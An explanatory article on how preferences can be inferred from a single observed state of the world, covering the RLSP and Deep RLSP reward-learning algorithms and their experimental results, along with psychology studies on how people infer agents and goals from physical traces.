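# Telling what people want from what they could not change, did by accident or did by habit, given only the state of the world

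## How a state of the world carries evidence of preferences

People change the places where they live and work, and the changes outlast the actions that made them. Someone who arrives later can still work out part of what those people wanted without having seen them act. Detectives and archaeologists do this in their work. Psychologists have studied how well ordinary people do it, and since 2019 a small line of machine learning research has tried to give robots the same ability. In all of this work the evidence is a *state*, a full description of the environment at the moment the observer finds it, with no record of how it came about.

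If people carry boxes and bicycles past a vase on a narrow table every day and it is still whole, an observer will conclude that somebody there cares about it, at least enough to avoid hitting it. *Learning what to do by simulating the past* (Lindner and Shah, 2021) reaches that conclusion by elimination. A resident who did not care about the vase would probably have broken it at some point, and one who wanted it broken would certainly have done so. The paper's other example is a house of cards. A visitor who walks in on one becomes careful at once, even if she has never seen one before, because somebody must have built it and nobody goes to that much trouble over something they don't care about. Lindner and Shah concede in a footnote that some visitors would rather knock it down. Even those visitors would know that this counted as destruction, so the observer can infer something about somebody's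 preferences without settling how to act on it.

### The likelihood ratio

Elimination is a rough version of the argument, since careless people are sometimes lucky with their vases. The exact version is that a state is evidence of a preference only so far as it is more probable with the preference than without it. The *likelihood ratio* measures this: how probable the observed state is if people have the preference, divided by how probable it is if they do not. Bayes' rule then says how far to move:

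odds after seeing the state = odds before × likelihood ratio

One intact vase is weaker evidence that people care about it than the argument by elimination suggests. In an invented example for the corridor, a vase that people pass daily survives with probability 0.98 if they care about it and 0.35 if they do not, a ratio of 0.98 / 0.35 = 2.8. An observer who began with even odds that they care now has odds of 2.8 to 1, or about 74%. One who began at 10%, perhaps because hardly anyone in that building seems to care about ornaments, ends at about 24%. Including Lindner and Shah's remaining character, who wants the vase broken, barely changes the result. If all three attitudes have a prior of one third, and the vase survives with probability 0.02 around someone who wants it broken, the probability of caring is 73%.

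*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) combines several observations by multiplying their probabilities, provided the observations are independent of each other given the preference. Intact vases in two different corridors would then give a likelihood ratio of about 7.8, which raises the probability of the preference from 50% to 89%. Two intact vases on the same table would not add up in this way, because anyone who avoids one also avoids the other.

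Now suppose that nobody ever uses the corridor. The vase survives with probability 1 whether or not anyone cares about it, so the ratio is 1 and the observer should not change her beliefs. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) includes such a case, in which the vase is well away from any route that the simulated resident, Alice, would sensibly take. The paper's algorithm gave the vase almost no importance. A ratio of 1 is no evidence against the preference either. The same paper points out that people want oxygen in the atmosphere, and that the atmosphere contains it in spite of what people do. The presence of oxygen is therefore no evidence that people want it, even though they want it very strongly.

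How much an observer can learn from an object also depends on whether the relevant behaviour leaves a mark. In Lindner and Shah's account of Alice's room, walking on the carpet leaves no visible trace, so the room looks the same whatever Alice thinks of carpets. Jeon and colleagues describe a pristine carpet beside a paved path to the same place. Feet would have left traces on that carpet, so its condition is good evidence that people have kept off it. Effort matters for a similar reason. Shah and Krasheninnikov (2019), in *Learning preferences by looking at the world*, contrast a vase that stays intact with one that gathers dust. Keeping a vase intact takes some effort, which Alice would make under few of the preferences she might have, whereas dust settles under nearly all of them.

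Children seem to grasp some of this before they go to school. In *Young Children Use Statistical Sampling to Infer the Preferences of Other People* (Kushnir, Xu and Wellman, 2010), children watched someone remove five toys of one type from a container. *The Child as Econometrician* describes a version in which a squirrel puppet took five red discs from a box where red discs made up 100%, 50% or 18% of the toys. Three- and four-year-olds then picked, from three toys, the one that Squirrel liked. Over two rounds, they chose the type it had taken an average of 0.96, 1.29 and 1.67 times, respectively. Drawing at random would always give five red discs from the first box, but only about once in 32 tries from the second and once in 5,000 from the third (treating the box as large). The children chose that type more often as a random draw became a less likely explanation, though their choices changed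 much less than the probabilities did. Toddlers passed a simpler test, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Preschoolers Use Statistics to Understand Others*. They credited an adult with a preference when the chosen type of toy made up 18% of the box, but not when it made up 82%, although the adult played happily with the toy in both cases.

### Rival explanations

The lower half of the ratio is where most mistakes happen. An observer who asks only whether the state fits the preference will find that it usually does. She also has to ask what else would have produced it, and there are four kinds of answer:

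- People could not change it. A tenant lives with brown bathroom tiles because her lease forbids her to replace them.
- Nature or chance made it. Fallen apples lie in a neat row because a furrow runs under the tree.
- Other people made it. The shoes in a student's hallway stand in pairs because his mother visited on Sunday.
- Habit left it in place. A sofa faces a blank wall because a television stood there until the family sold it, and nobody has moved the sofa since.

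Each of these makes the state likely even without the preference in question, and so pulls the ratio towards 1. They differ in what else the observer can still learn. The shoes are poor evidence of the student's preferences but fairly good evidence of his mother's. The sofa was once evidence of what the family preferred, but now illustrates *inertia*, the tendency to leave an earlier choice in place whether or not anyone still prefers it. The tiles are poor evidence because of the tenant's *opportunity set*, the actions that she could take and knew of. If that set never included replacing the tiles, their presence doesn't show whether she likes them.

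A rival need not be certain to do damage. Suppose the observer of the corridor thinks it as likely as not that the vase stood behind glass until this morning, where nobody could have touched it. The probability of survival becomes 0.99 for people who care (half of 1 plus half of 0.98) and 0.675 for people who don't. The ratio falls from 2.8 to about 1.5, and the conclusion from 74% to 59%. (This takes the glass to be there for some unrelated reason. If one of the residents put it up to protect the vase, the glass is evidence too, and better evidence than the vase.)

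People make this correction in at least some settings. In a preregistered experiment in *Entropy, order and agency* (Schachner and Kim, 2018), participants looked at orderly outcomes and judged whether a person or an object had been present. They inferred a person only when the surroundings offered no physical cause for the order. But in a review of the psychology of physical traces, Jara-Ettinger and Schachner (2024) note that people also tend to see agents, including supernatural ones, behind order they cannot otherwise explain. Failing to think of a natural cause is therefore a poor reason to consider one unlikely.

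### From wants to states

The figures 0.98 and 0.35 above were assumed. To calculate them, an observer needs a model of how people and their surroundings produce states. In the model used in the machine-learning work, *actions* are the things a person can do at each step, such as walking straight on or stepping aside. *Dynamics* are the rules by which one state leads to the next, with or without human action. For example, a vase that somebody knocks over stays broken, and dust settles by itself. A *feature* is a measured property of a state, such as the number of broken vases. A *reward function* is a numerical score over states that represents what a person wants. Shah and colleagues use the simplest kind, which multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. "Alice cares about the vase" then means that the number of broken vases has a negative weight in her reward function,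 and "Alice is indifferent" means that the weight is zero.

The remaining part connects wants to actions. If people always did what was best by their own lights, a single clumsy afternoon would refute every hypothesis about them. Most of this literature therefore adopts *Boltzmann rationality*, the assumption that people choose better actions with exponentially higher probability, but not always. Jeon and colleagues write the probability that a person with reward function r picks option c from a set of options C in this way (here in its simplest form, where each option has a definite result):

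P(c | r, C) = exp(β · r(c)) / Σ exp(β · r(c′)), summing over every option c′ in C

The *rationality parameter* β sets how reliably the person picks the better option. When β is zero, the person chooses at random, and as β grows, the probability of choosing the best option approaches one. When an action affects what happens many steps later, the total reward the person can expect from that action onwards replaces r(c).

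We can treat the corridor as a single choice between walking carefully and rushing. Walking carefully takes 0.62 units of trouble and keeps the vase whole, while rushing takes no trouble and breaks it. People who care about the vase score breaking it at −4.5, and indifferent people score it at 0. With β = 1, the formula gives careful walking a probability of 0.98 for people who care and 0.35 for indifferent people, which are the figures used earlier. With β = 2, the ratio of these probabilities rises from 2.8 to about 4.5. With β = 0, the vase survives half the time in either case, so its survival is no evidence of whether people care. An observer therefore learns more from an intact vase about people who reliably act on what they want than about people who don't. This is a reason to worry about the formula, because human error is often more systematic than it allows.

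An observer has as much reason to doubt the assumed set of options C as the assumed value of β. The options are known when an experimenter offers someone two of them, but an observer of a finished room has to guess what they were. Jeon and colleagues warn that a wrong guess can spoil the inference about the reward. For example, an observer who assumes that the tenant with the brown tiles could have had white ones will think she is very fond of brown.

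A household makes thousands of choices, and many different histories can end in the same state. The probability of the state under a given reward function is therefore the sum of the probabilities of all the histories that end in it. Each history's probability is the product of the probabilities of its choices and of the events that followed them. The sum depends on how far back the histories go and what the house looked like when they began, and the observer normally knows neither.

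Lopez-Brau, Kwon and Jara-Ettinger, in *Social inferences from physical evidence via Bayesian event reconstruction*, tested whether people's judgements follow a sum of this kind. They showed 40 adults 23 plans of a small room with one pile of cookie crumbs, three corners that a person might be heading for and up to three doors. Participants rated which corner the unseen person wanted and, where there was more than one door, which door she had used. The model added up possible paths, giving shorter ones a higher probability and assuming that the crumbs were equally likely to fall anywhere along the path. Its predictions correlated with the average judgements at 0.94, and were uncertain in the same cases as people's judgements. But participants had been told that the person went directly to a single goal and was equally likely to enter by any door, which ruled out wandering, changes of mind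 and most other rival explanations before the task began. The result is good evidence that people can weigh up possible pasts, but little evidence about whether they would have thought of the rival explanations unprompted.

Computing the sum by brute force takes a lot of computation. For a similar task in a room of fewer than 49 squares, an earlier version of this method needed over 300,000 simulated walks per goal, because most of them never crossed the observed square. In *Inferring the Future by Imagining the Past*, Chandra, Chen and colleagues (2023) got comparable results from ten walks per goal by starting at the observed position and tracing paths backwards.

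### Where the idea came from

AI researchers took up this subject because the instructions people give robots leave things out. Shah and Krasheninnikov imagine a robot waiter that earns one point for each dish it serves and does better by being quick. Nothing in that rule stops it from trailing oil across the furniture, knocking over the wine or splitting one dish into several small ones to collect more points. The designers didn't mean to permit any of this, but they forgot to forbid it because the furniture was already clean and the wine already upright, and people rarely think to ask for what they have. Researchers call such damage *side effects*. John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described a related difficulty decades earlier, the frame problem, in which a description of what an action changes must somehow also cover everything it leaves the same.

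One remedy is to penalise the robot for any difference between what happens and what would have happened had it done nothing. This penalises harmless changes as well as harmful ones. Such a robot might buy a coffee rather than make one, to avoid affecting the water and the coffee machine. Shah and Krasheninnikov argue that doing nothing seems a sensible standard because people have already arranged their surroundings to suit themselves, so most changes would be for the worse. If they are right, the arrangement contains information about which changes people would mind, and a robot could use it to fill in what its instructions omit.

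Reinforcement learning searches for behaviour that scores well on a given reward function. Inverse reinforcement learning, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out in 2000, works backwards from a record of what somebody did to a reward function that would make the record probable. It normally needs demonstrations, or at least a sequence of states. Shah and colleagues' algorithm, Reward Learning by Simulating the Past (RLSP), uses only the last state and sums over the possible histories that led to it. They describe its assumptions as unrealistic, in particular that the observer fully knows the dynamics and that somebody has chosen the right features by hand. They saw no way around this with only a single state, because an observer who does not know how the world behaves on its own can hardly tell which parts of it people made.

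## Inferring a reward from one observed state

RLSP, the algorithm of Shah and colleagues, looks for the reward weights under which the observed state is most probable. An observer can compare two hypotheses about one vase by hand, but RLSP has to choose among infinitely many, because each feature of a state can have any weight, positive or negative. Shah and Krasheninnikov introduce it by first describing a cruder method that nobody could run in practice, which simulates what Alice would have done with every possible reward function and keeps the functions that lead to the room as the robot finds it. RLSP instead starts from one guess at the weights and improves it repeatedly.

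### The calculation

Call the observed state s₀ and the list of weights θ, so that a state s with features f(s) has the reward θ · f(s). Alice began acting T steps earlier, in the starting state s₋T. (T is the *past horizon*. For now, suppose that the observer knows both.)

The calculation begins with what Alice would do if θ were right. Shah and colleagues assume that she is Boltzmann-rational, so in state s she takes action a with probability

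π(a | s, θ) = exp(Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(Q(s, a′)), summing over every action a′ open to her

Here Q(s, a) is the reward of the present state plus the value of whatever follows from the action:

Q(s, a) = θ · f(s) + Σ D(s′ | s, a) · V(s′), summing over every possible next state s′

D is the dynamics, the probability that s′ follows when Alice does a in s. V(s′) = ln Σ exp(Q(s′, a′)) is a softened maximum, which is close to the highest Q available in s′ when one action is much better than the rest. Rewards after the moment of observation don't count, so the computer can calculate all these values backwards from the last step. The formulas omit the rationality parameter β, which is the same as setting it to 1. Doubling every weight has the same effect as doubling β would, so a large weight can mean either a strong preference or a person who rarely makes mistakes.

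Next comes the probability of one complete history τ, meaning a particular sequence of states and actions:

p(τ | θ) = p(s₋T) · Π π(aₜ | sₜ, θ) · D(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ), multiplying over the steps t = −T, …, −1

The first factor is the probability of the starting state, and the others are the probabilities of Alice's choices and of the world's responses. Only the π factors depend on θ. The observer did not see the history, so she adds up all those that fit:

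p(s₀ | θ) = Σ p(τ | θ), summing over every history τ that ends in s₀

To improve its guess, RLSP needs to know how this probability would change if it raised or lowered each weight a little. That is the gradient, and Shah and colleagues show that it is a weighted average over possible pasts:

∇ ln p(s₀ | θ) = Σ p(τ | s₀, θ) · ∇ ln p(τ | θ), summing over the same histories

The first factor is the probability that τ is what really happened, given the observed state and the current guess. The second is the change in the weights that would make τ more probable, which is what ordinary inverse reinforcement learning calculates for a person whom somebody has watched. RLSP in effect treats every possible past as a demonstration and lets the more plausible ones count for more. In a world without chance events, the second factor is a subtraction:

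∇ ln p(τ | θ) = total of each feature along τ − total expected from the same start under θ

A feature's weight rises if the feature turns up more often in the history than the current guess predicts, and falls if it turns up less often. When an action's result is partly random, the formula has a third term that corrects for luck. Alice didn't know which result her action would have, so the one that followed is no evidence that she preferred it to the others.

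Suppose Alice has crossed a room once, by one of four equally long routes. One goes straight through a vase, two go round it over carpets, and one goes round it over bare boards. If all the weights start at zero, each route has a probability of 1/4. The vase is still whole, which rules out the first route and leaves the other three with a probability of 1/3 each. Alice breaks no vases on those three, whereas someone with zero weights would break 1/4 of a vase on average, so the gradient for broken vases is 0 − 1/4 = −1/4. The probability of crossing a carpet is 2/3 for the three remaining routes and 1/2 for the original four, so the gradient for carpets is 2/3 − 1/2 = +1/6. After one step, the algorithm has given broken vases a negative weight, which is sensible, but it has also given carpets a positive weight only because they lie on the way round the vase.

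In anything much larger, a computer cannot list every history. Five possible actions at each of ten steps make almost ten million sequences. But many of these pass through the same states, so RLSP can use dynamic programming. For each state at each step, it stores the total probability of getting there and a running total of the gradient, and it computes the next step's values from these alone. The work then grows linearly with T instead of exponentially.

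The search also needs something to stop the weights from growing without limit. In the corridor where walking carefully took 0.62 units of trouble, a more negative weight on breaking the vase makes its survival more probable, so −100 fits better than −10 and no finite weight fits best. Shah and colleagues therefore add a Gaussian prior, a bell curve that makes extreme weights improbable before anyone has looked at the room. The surviving vase determines the sign of the weight, but its size depends heavily on the prior. If the curve is centred on zero, the weight in the corridor settles at about −0.5 with a standard deviation of 1 and about −1.9 with a standard deviation of 3.

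### Vases, apples and batteries

Shah and colleagues tested RLSP in gridworlds, which are simulated rooms made of squares. Each room came with a task for the robot whose specification left out something that Alice wanted, except in one easy case. The algorithm received the starting state, one later state and a short list of features, and the robot then acted on the sum of the inferred reward and the instruction. (A reward inferred from a state tends to score that state highest, so a robot with nothing else to go on will often just stand still.)

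They compared RLSP with three other approaches. In the first, the robot followed the instruction alone. The second penalised the robot for any difference between the current features and those it had first observed. The third used *relative reachability*, which Victoria Krakovna and colleagues proposed in 2018. This method penalises a robot for making states harder to reach than they would have been if it had done nothing. Breaking a vase, for example, puts every state with a whole vase out of reach.

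| Approach | Room with vase | Apple collection | Batteries, easy | Batteries, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction alone | fails | fails | succeeds | fails |
| Penalising deviation | succeeds | fails | succeeds if the penalty is small | fails |
| Relative reachability | succeeds | fails | succeeds if the penalty is small | fails |
| RLSP | succeeds | succeeds | succeeds | succeeds |

In the first room, the robot had to reach a purple door, and the shortest route went through a vase. The features were the number of broken vases, whether someone was standing on a carpet, and the position of each door. RLSP put a negative weight on broken vases and a small positive weight on carpets, because most of the routes Alice could have taken to her own door without breaking the vase crossed a carpet. The carpet weight did no harm here, but in a house where the owner likes people to keep off the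 carpets, a robot with the same weight would prefer to walk on them. The two simpler methods, which use penalties, also protected the vase, so this room gives little reason to prefer inference to them.

The apple room had three apple trees and a basket, which was empty at the start and held two apples when the robot arrived. The robot's instruction was blank. RLSP gave apples in the basket a positive weight, apples on trees a negative weight and carrying an apple a small positive weight, and the robot continued Alice's harvest. Neither penalty could produce this behaviour, because a penalty for change can only make a robot leave things alone. Shah and colleagues admit that some of these weights are spurious. Presumably they arise in the same way as the one on carpets, because Alice had taken every apple in the basket from a tree and carried it, so all three features changed together.

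In the battery room, a toy train stopped after ten steps unless somebody gave it a new battery. Two batteries were available at the start. When the robot arrived, one was left and the train was still running. The instruction covered the train and the purple door in the easy version, but only the door in the hard version. Both penalties treated using a battery as damage. With either one, the robot failed the hard version and passed the easy one only when the penalty was too small to outweigh the instruction. RLSP inferred that Alice wanted the train to run, and the robot fetched the remaining battery for it.

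RLSP also inferred that Alice disliked batteries. In this room, someone who wants the train to run will use up batteries, and someone who wants fewer batteries will put them in the train, so the two preferences predict nearly the same behaviour. They would lead to different behaviour in a house with a dustbin, where a robot trained to reduce the number of batteries might throw away a full packet. RLSP attributes the observed state partly to each preference and returns one set of weights, with no indication that a quite different set would have explained the state almost as well. Shah and colleagues also tried sampling many values of θ in proportion to their probability, which could in principle reveal such an ambiguity, but this was slower and noisier in their first experiments and they didn't pursue it.

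The paper presents these rooms as proofs of concept, meant to show the method's properties, and reports the signs of the weights but not their values. The tests show that one state can contain enough information to recover a task or a forbidden side effect if the observer has the correct dynamics and starting state and a good list of features. They don't measure how often a real room would contain that much information.

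### Why the features cannot come from the same state

The method depends on its list of features more than it might seem to. Lindner and Shah explain that dropping the list and letting the algorithm consider any reward function, perhaps with a neural network in place of the weighted sum, would probably fail. An unrestricted search may settle on a *degenerate* reward, such as one that gives 1 to the exact state observed and 0 to every other.

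A reward for exactly the observed state can explain the observation better than any sensible preference, because people who wanted this precise arrangement would have aimed for it, while people who only want their vases whole could have left the room in many other conditions. Yet the reward is useless to a robot, which would treat a moved chair as being as bad as a broken vase. Basing the reward on a short list of features guards against this. Many states have the same number of broken vases, for example, so no weight on that number can single one out.

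*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes inferring a reward even from complete records of behaviour as ill-posed, since many reward functions can produce the same behaviour. But these records at least show what people did in a variety of situations. A single state provides much less evidence for choosing between candidate features, so an algorithm that learns its own features has to learn them from other data.

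### Simulating backwards

Lindner and Shah took this route in 2021 with Deep RLSP. They let a simulated body move at random, then trained a neural network called a variational autoencoder to encode each of the body's states as 30 numbers from which the network could reconstruct the state. The reward was still a weighted sum of features, now those 30 numbers, so they only had to infer the weights from the observed state.

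There was a second obstacle. Dynamic programming needs a list of all the states, and a body whose joints can have any angle and speed has infinitely many. Deep RLSP therefore samples pasts by working backwards, with the help of two more neural networks. An *inverse policy* takes a state and guesses which action has just led to it. A model of the *inverse environment dynamics* takes the state and that action and guesses the state before. Alternating between them takes the simulation further and further into the past. Each update of the weights then has three steps:

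1. Simulate backwards from the observed state for T steps, and add up the features along the way.
2. Start from the earliest state reached, simulate forwards for T steps with a person who has the current reward function, and add up the features again.
3. Subtract the second total from the first and move the weights in that direction.

The two simulations differ because only the backward one has to pass through the observed state. Suppose the current guess is that Alice wants to break a vase, but the vase is whole in the observed state. The vase stays whole throughout the backward simulation, but Alice breaks it in the forward one. This difference raises the weight on whole vases and lowers the weight on broken ones. When the two simulations' totals agree, the algorithm has found a reward function under which Alice would act as she seems to have acted. Lindner and Shah drop the correction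 for luck, which is zero on average and takes a lot of computation.

In practice, the inverse models in Deep RLSP were hard to train. Small errors build up with each backward step, so training began with T = 1 and gradually increased it to 10. Increasing T to 30 gave worse results. Deep RLSP does not need hand-written features, but it still needs a simulator of the forward dynamics, because the reward and behaviour it produced with a learned model did not carry over to the actual environment.

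Their main tests used MuJoCo, a physics simulator, with three bodies: a pendulum to be balanced upright, a two-legged runner called the half-cheetah and a one-legged hopper. For each task they trained an expert on the true reward and took 1, 10 or 50 states from its movements. They gave Deep RLSP only those states, which included each joint's speed as well as its position. They then trained a new policy, or way of behaving, on the inferred reward and scored that policy on the true reward.

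For comparison they used GAIL, an imitation method that also received the expert's action and the state that followed it. They also tried a shortcut called AverageFeatures, which ignores the past altogether. It sets the weights in proportion to the features of the observed state itself, so that a state scores well for resembling what the observer found. This is a milder relative of the degenerate reward. The results from a single observed state were as follows, averaged over three runs, with standard errors in brackets:

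| Task | Expert | Deep RLSP | AverageFeatures | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balance the pendulum | 1,000 | 303 (299) | 6 (2) | 1,000 (0) |
| Cheetah, forwards | 13,236 | 4,591 (2,073) | 6,466 (3,343) | −288 (55) |
| Cheetah, backwards | 13,361 | 5,730 (2,733) | 12,443 (645) | −335 (46) |
| Hopper, a fall ends the run | 3,274 | 68 (8) | 99 (45) | 991 (9) |
| Hopper, a fall costs points | 3,363 | 1,850 (634) | 2,537 (363) | 990 (9) |

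Deep RLSP scored about a third as high as the expert at running forwards when given a single state, and about half as high when given ten. Lindner and Shah report that an earlier method, which learns from people's judgements of pairs of video clips, needed 750 comparisons to make a simulated cheetah run forwards. However, Deep RLSP's states came from an expert that already knew how to run, so it avoids the need for these comparisons only where somebody has done the task before.

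The hopper's two rows differ because of how the policies fail. Deep RLSP's hopper hops but tends to fall forwards, which ends the run under the first way of scoring. GAIL's hopper stands still or topples slowly, and collects points in the meantime.

The AverageFeatures shortcut had a higher average score than Deep RLSP on every task except the pendulum. Most of those gaps are well within the errors, but the gap for running backwards is hard to attribute to chance. AverageFeatures reached 93% of the expert's score there and Deep RLSP reached 43%, and AverageFeatures kept a clear lead with 10 and 50 states. Lindner and Shah call this surprising, and suggest that a single state specifies the running task very well. The state includes speeds, so a cheetah observed in mid-stride is already moving backwards fast, and a cheetah that keeps resembling it must do the same. With several observed states,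 the resemblance has to be to their average. A variant called Waypoints, which rewarded closeness to any one of the states, scored −80 for running backwards with ten states, while AverageFeatures scored 12,829.

The shortcut plainly failed only on the pendulum, but this is weaker evidence for Deep RLSP than a score of 303 against 6 suggests. Scores on this task cannot fall below zero, so an average of 303 over three runs with a standard error of 299 means that one run scored about 900 and the other two scored next to nothing. With 10 and 50 states, too, only one run in three did well. Because a pendulum that moves at random falls at once, the inverse model never learned what a balanced one looks like, so Lindner and Shah added the expert's own balancing to the training data. Even with this help, Deep RLSP usually failed, while GAIL balanced the pendulum every time.

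### When the past is worth reconstructing

Two further sets of experiments make a better case for simulating the past. In one, Lindner and Shah tested Deep RLSP on movements for which nobody had written a reward, including a cheetah balancing on its front leg. From one state partway through the balancing, Deep RLSP learned to balance and edge forwards similarly, though it sometimes dropped back onto its feet or fell over. The shortcuts produced nothing that looked like the original. Lindner and Shah judged this from videos because their numerical measure was inconclusive. A second skill, a leaping run, was harder. Deep RLSP learned an erratic hop from one state, slightly bigger jumps from ten and a fairly close match from fifty. Lindner and Shah speculate that balancing was easier because the low joint speeds in that state ruled out a flip, whereas a cheetah in mid-air could be partway through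 many kinds of jump.

In the same experiment, the policies that Deep RLSP learned while inferring the reward were better than those Lindner and Shah got by training for longer on the final reward. With the longer training, the balancing cheetah tended to fall over or do forward flips. The inferred reward was good enough to guide a short period of training, but it was a partly wrong description of what the original cheetah was trying to do.

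The other set is the group of gridworlds from 2019. Lindner and Shah ran Deep RLSP there with the original hand-written features, since nothing about the square in front of a door would tell a neural network that it matters. It did the right thing wherever the exact algorithm had. The shortcut went wrong in several different ways:

- In the room with the vase it broke the vase, for a rather silly reason. The feature counts *broken* vases, of which the observed state has none, so its weight came out as zero. Lindner and Shah expect that counting whole vases would have fixed this.
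- With the apples it partly succeeded. It rewarded apples in the basket, but also rewarded staying where Alice had been standing, so the robot neglected the furthest tree.
- With the batteries it drew the wrong conclusion. One battery was left, so it rewarded having batteries and the robot let the train run down.

AverageFeatures also broke things in a room with a moving toy train. But the batteries are the most useful case for deciding when to simulate the past, because that failure doesn't depend on how someone happened to write a feature. AverageFeatures can only reward more of whatever the state contains. That is enough when the thing people wanted is visible in the state, such as speed or a basket of apples. It fails when people used something up to get what they wanted, because what remains looks like something they were saving. Suppose a kitchen has a fresh loaf on the table and half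 a bag of flour in the cupboard. A robot rewarded for keeping the kitchen as it found it will protect the flour as carefully as the loaf, while a robot that works out where the loaf came from has a reason to use the flour.

### Work since 2021

The 2019 and 2021 papers are still the founding work on learning a reward from one state. Shah also wrote his dissertation, *Extracting and Using Preference Information from the State of the World*, on the idea. He argues that existing methods need a lot of expensive human feedback even for simple tasks, and that the state adds to what people reveal through their instructions and actions.

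The closest successor is a 2023 method by Chandra and colleagues, which traces paths backwards in a similar way to Deep RLSP. They wanted to model how people read a scene, so their method returns a probability for each possible goal instead of a single best reward. It also allows for the possibility that the person had not yet reached their goal when the observer arrived. In one of their tasks, someone is spelling a word with six lettered blocks when a fire alarm sends them out of the room, and the observer has to say which word it was and which blocks the person had touched. The method's answers correlated strongly with the judgements of 200 participants across this and two other kinds of task. But it has to go through the possible goals one at a time, and in the main version each goal is a single state that the person wants to reach. This makes it better suited to inferring which word someone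 was spelling than to inferring that they would rather not knock over a vase on the way to their goal.

In most recent work on related problems, the observer has more information than a single state. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026), the observer sees every state and action of someone who is still learning what is rewarding. *Personalized Robotic Object Rearrangement from Scene Context* (2025) is closer to the household robot that Shah and Krasheninnikov imagined. Its robot has to put new objects where the user would want them in a partly arranged room, using both the current arrangement and earlier observations of the user arranging things. *Explaining Why Things Go Where They Go* (2025) explains household arrangements by four considerations: practical use of space, habitual convenience, keeping related things together and common sense about where things belong. RLSP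 does not model habitual convenience separately. If Alice's keys are by the door out of habit, RLSP can only treat their position as something she wanted or as a slip.

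## Ruling out nature and chance

Much of what an observer finds in a room would be there regardless of what anyone wanted. Dust settles, doors swing shut in a draught and people drop things. Before she asks why someone would want a feature of the state, she needs its *no-intention baseline*, the probability that it would have been there if nobody had intended it. This probability is the denominator of the likelihood ratio. She can't estimate it from the room itself, because the people who used the room did intend things.

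### Calculating the baseline

If she knows the dynamics, she can calculate it by taking a likely starting state, running the world forward many times with nobody trying to bring the feature about, and counting how often the feature appears anyway. If a door ends up closed in 90 runs out of 100, finding it closed multiplies the odds that someone wanted it closed by at most 1 / 0.9, or about 1.1.

"Nobody intended it" can mean that nobody was there, or that people were there and didn't care. The difference matters little for the house of cards, which "certainly didn't build itself", as Lindner and Shah put it, and which people who don't care about card houses wouldn't build by accident either. It matters much more for the vase in the corridor, which is sure to survive in an empty building but usually breaks around indifferent people. An empty building is the right comparison for deciding whether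 anyone has been there. To find out what the people who were there wanted, an observer has to compare them with people who went about their business but were indifferent to the feature in question. RLSP makes the second comparison, since a person with a weight of zero on broken vases still walks about and pursues her other goals.

To test whether RLSP could recognise things that happen by themselves, Shah and colleagues added a toy train to the room with the vase. Unlike the train in the battery room, it ran without Alice's help, but it broke if anyone stepped on it. The features included every position the train could occupy and whether it was broken. RLSP gave broken trains a negative weight and gave the positions no weight, although they changed all the time. As long as nobody steps on the train, it passes through the same positions whatever Alice wants. The total for each position is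 therefore the same in any possible past as the total the algorithm expected, so the gradient is zero and the weight stays at zero. Whether the train is broken does depend on where Alice walks, so an intact train is evidence of what she wants, just as an intact vase is.

With these weights, the robot reached the purple door without damaging anything. A robot penalized for any deviation from the features it first observed broke the train immediately, because a broken train stays where it is. Relative reachability, which penalizes making states unreachable, did protect the train, but it too needs a model of the dynamics.

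An observer with a wrong model of the dynamics can infer a preference that nobody has, which is worse than learning nothing. Shah gives the example of an observer that can tell dusty vases from clean ones but doesn't know that dust settles. It finds a dusty vase and concludes that Alice wants it dusty. Suppose that a vase gathers dust within a week unless somebody wipes it. It might be dusty with probability 0.99 if Alice likes dust and 0.95 if she doesn't care, a likelihood ratio of 1.04. An observer who believes that vases stay clean until somebody dirties them might put these probabilities at 0.9 and 0.02, a ratio of 45.

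The same mistake can hide a real preference. A clean vase is good evidence that Alice wants it clean, because dust would settle on it if nobody kept wiping it. If the vase is clean with probability 0.9 when she wants it clean and 0.05 when she doesn't care, the likelihood ratio is 18. An observer who doesn't know about dust expects a clean vase in either case, and so learns almost nothing from seeing one.

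Without a model of the dynamics, an observer can only look for regularities and preserve them. Shah points out that this sometimes works. In a house with many whole vases and no broken ones, a robot that preserves the pattern will keep the vases whole. But most cliffs have no warning signs near them, and because the robot treats whatever is common as wanted, it might stop people from putting one up. The observer should learn more about what people want from one cliff with a sign than from a thousand without, because wind and rain would never produce a sign, while bare cliffs are roughly what the baseline predicts, since a cliff has no sign until somebody brings one.

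The observer has to get the dynamics from something other than the observed state. Shah and colleagues suggest that a robot could learn them while it acts, and revise its estimate of Alice's preferences as its model of the world improves. They also suggest that a robot could explore and compare the states it reaches with the one it first observed, which would give it a rough idea of what activity without Alice's goals produces. Shah is not very worried about the requirement, because dynamics are ordinary facts that a machine can learn without knowing what anyone values. This is more reassuring for dust, which a robot can study on any shelf, than for causes the observer has never thought of, since she won't know that her baseline lacks them.

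### Order, errors and who could have made them

People begin in infancy to use order as a sign of an agent (someone or something that acts on purpose). *The Social Representation of the Physical World* (Lopez-Brau, 2023) describes an experiment by Newman and colleagues in which 12-month-olds saw a ball turn a heap of red and blue blocks into two neat columns. The infants looked longer when the ball was plain, which researchers usually interpret as surprise, but not when it had features such as eyes.

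They might simply have learned that tidy things go with people. *Entropy, order and agency* tested whether adults do anything cleverer, with a staircase whose steps played notes like the bars of a xylophone. Sixty participants learned how the staircase worked. Then a curtain covered it, something came out of a pipe at the top, and they heard five notes. They had to judge whether a billiard ball or a cartoon character called Fred had made the sound, on a scale from −2 (definitely the ball) to +2 (definitely Fred). On one staircase the notes ran from high to low, so that a ball rolling down would play a descending scale. On the other the notes were jumbled, and so was the tune that a ball would play. Every participant judged three tunes on each staircase, with these average ratings:

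| Tune | Staircase in order | Jumbled staircase |
|---|---|---|
| Descending scale | −0.72 | +1.07 |
| Jumbled notes | +1.20 | −0.43 |
| Ascending scale | +0.82 | +0.87 |

Participants credited Fred with the descending scale on the jumbled staircase, but credited the ball with it on the ordered staircase, where a rolling ball would have played it. The pattern reversed for the jumbled notes, which participants credited to Fred on the ordered staircase because a ball could not have skipped about. Order did not count as extra evidence for Fred. A ball couldn't have played either the ascending scale or the jumbled notes on the ordered staircase, and the ascending scale got a slightly lower rating than the jumbled notes, though the difference could easily be chance.

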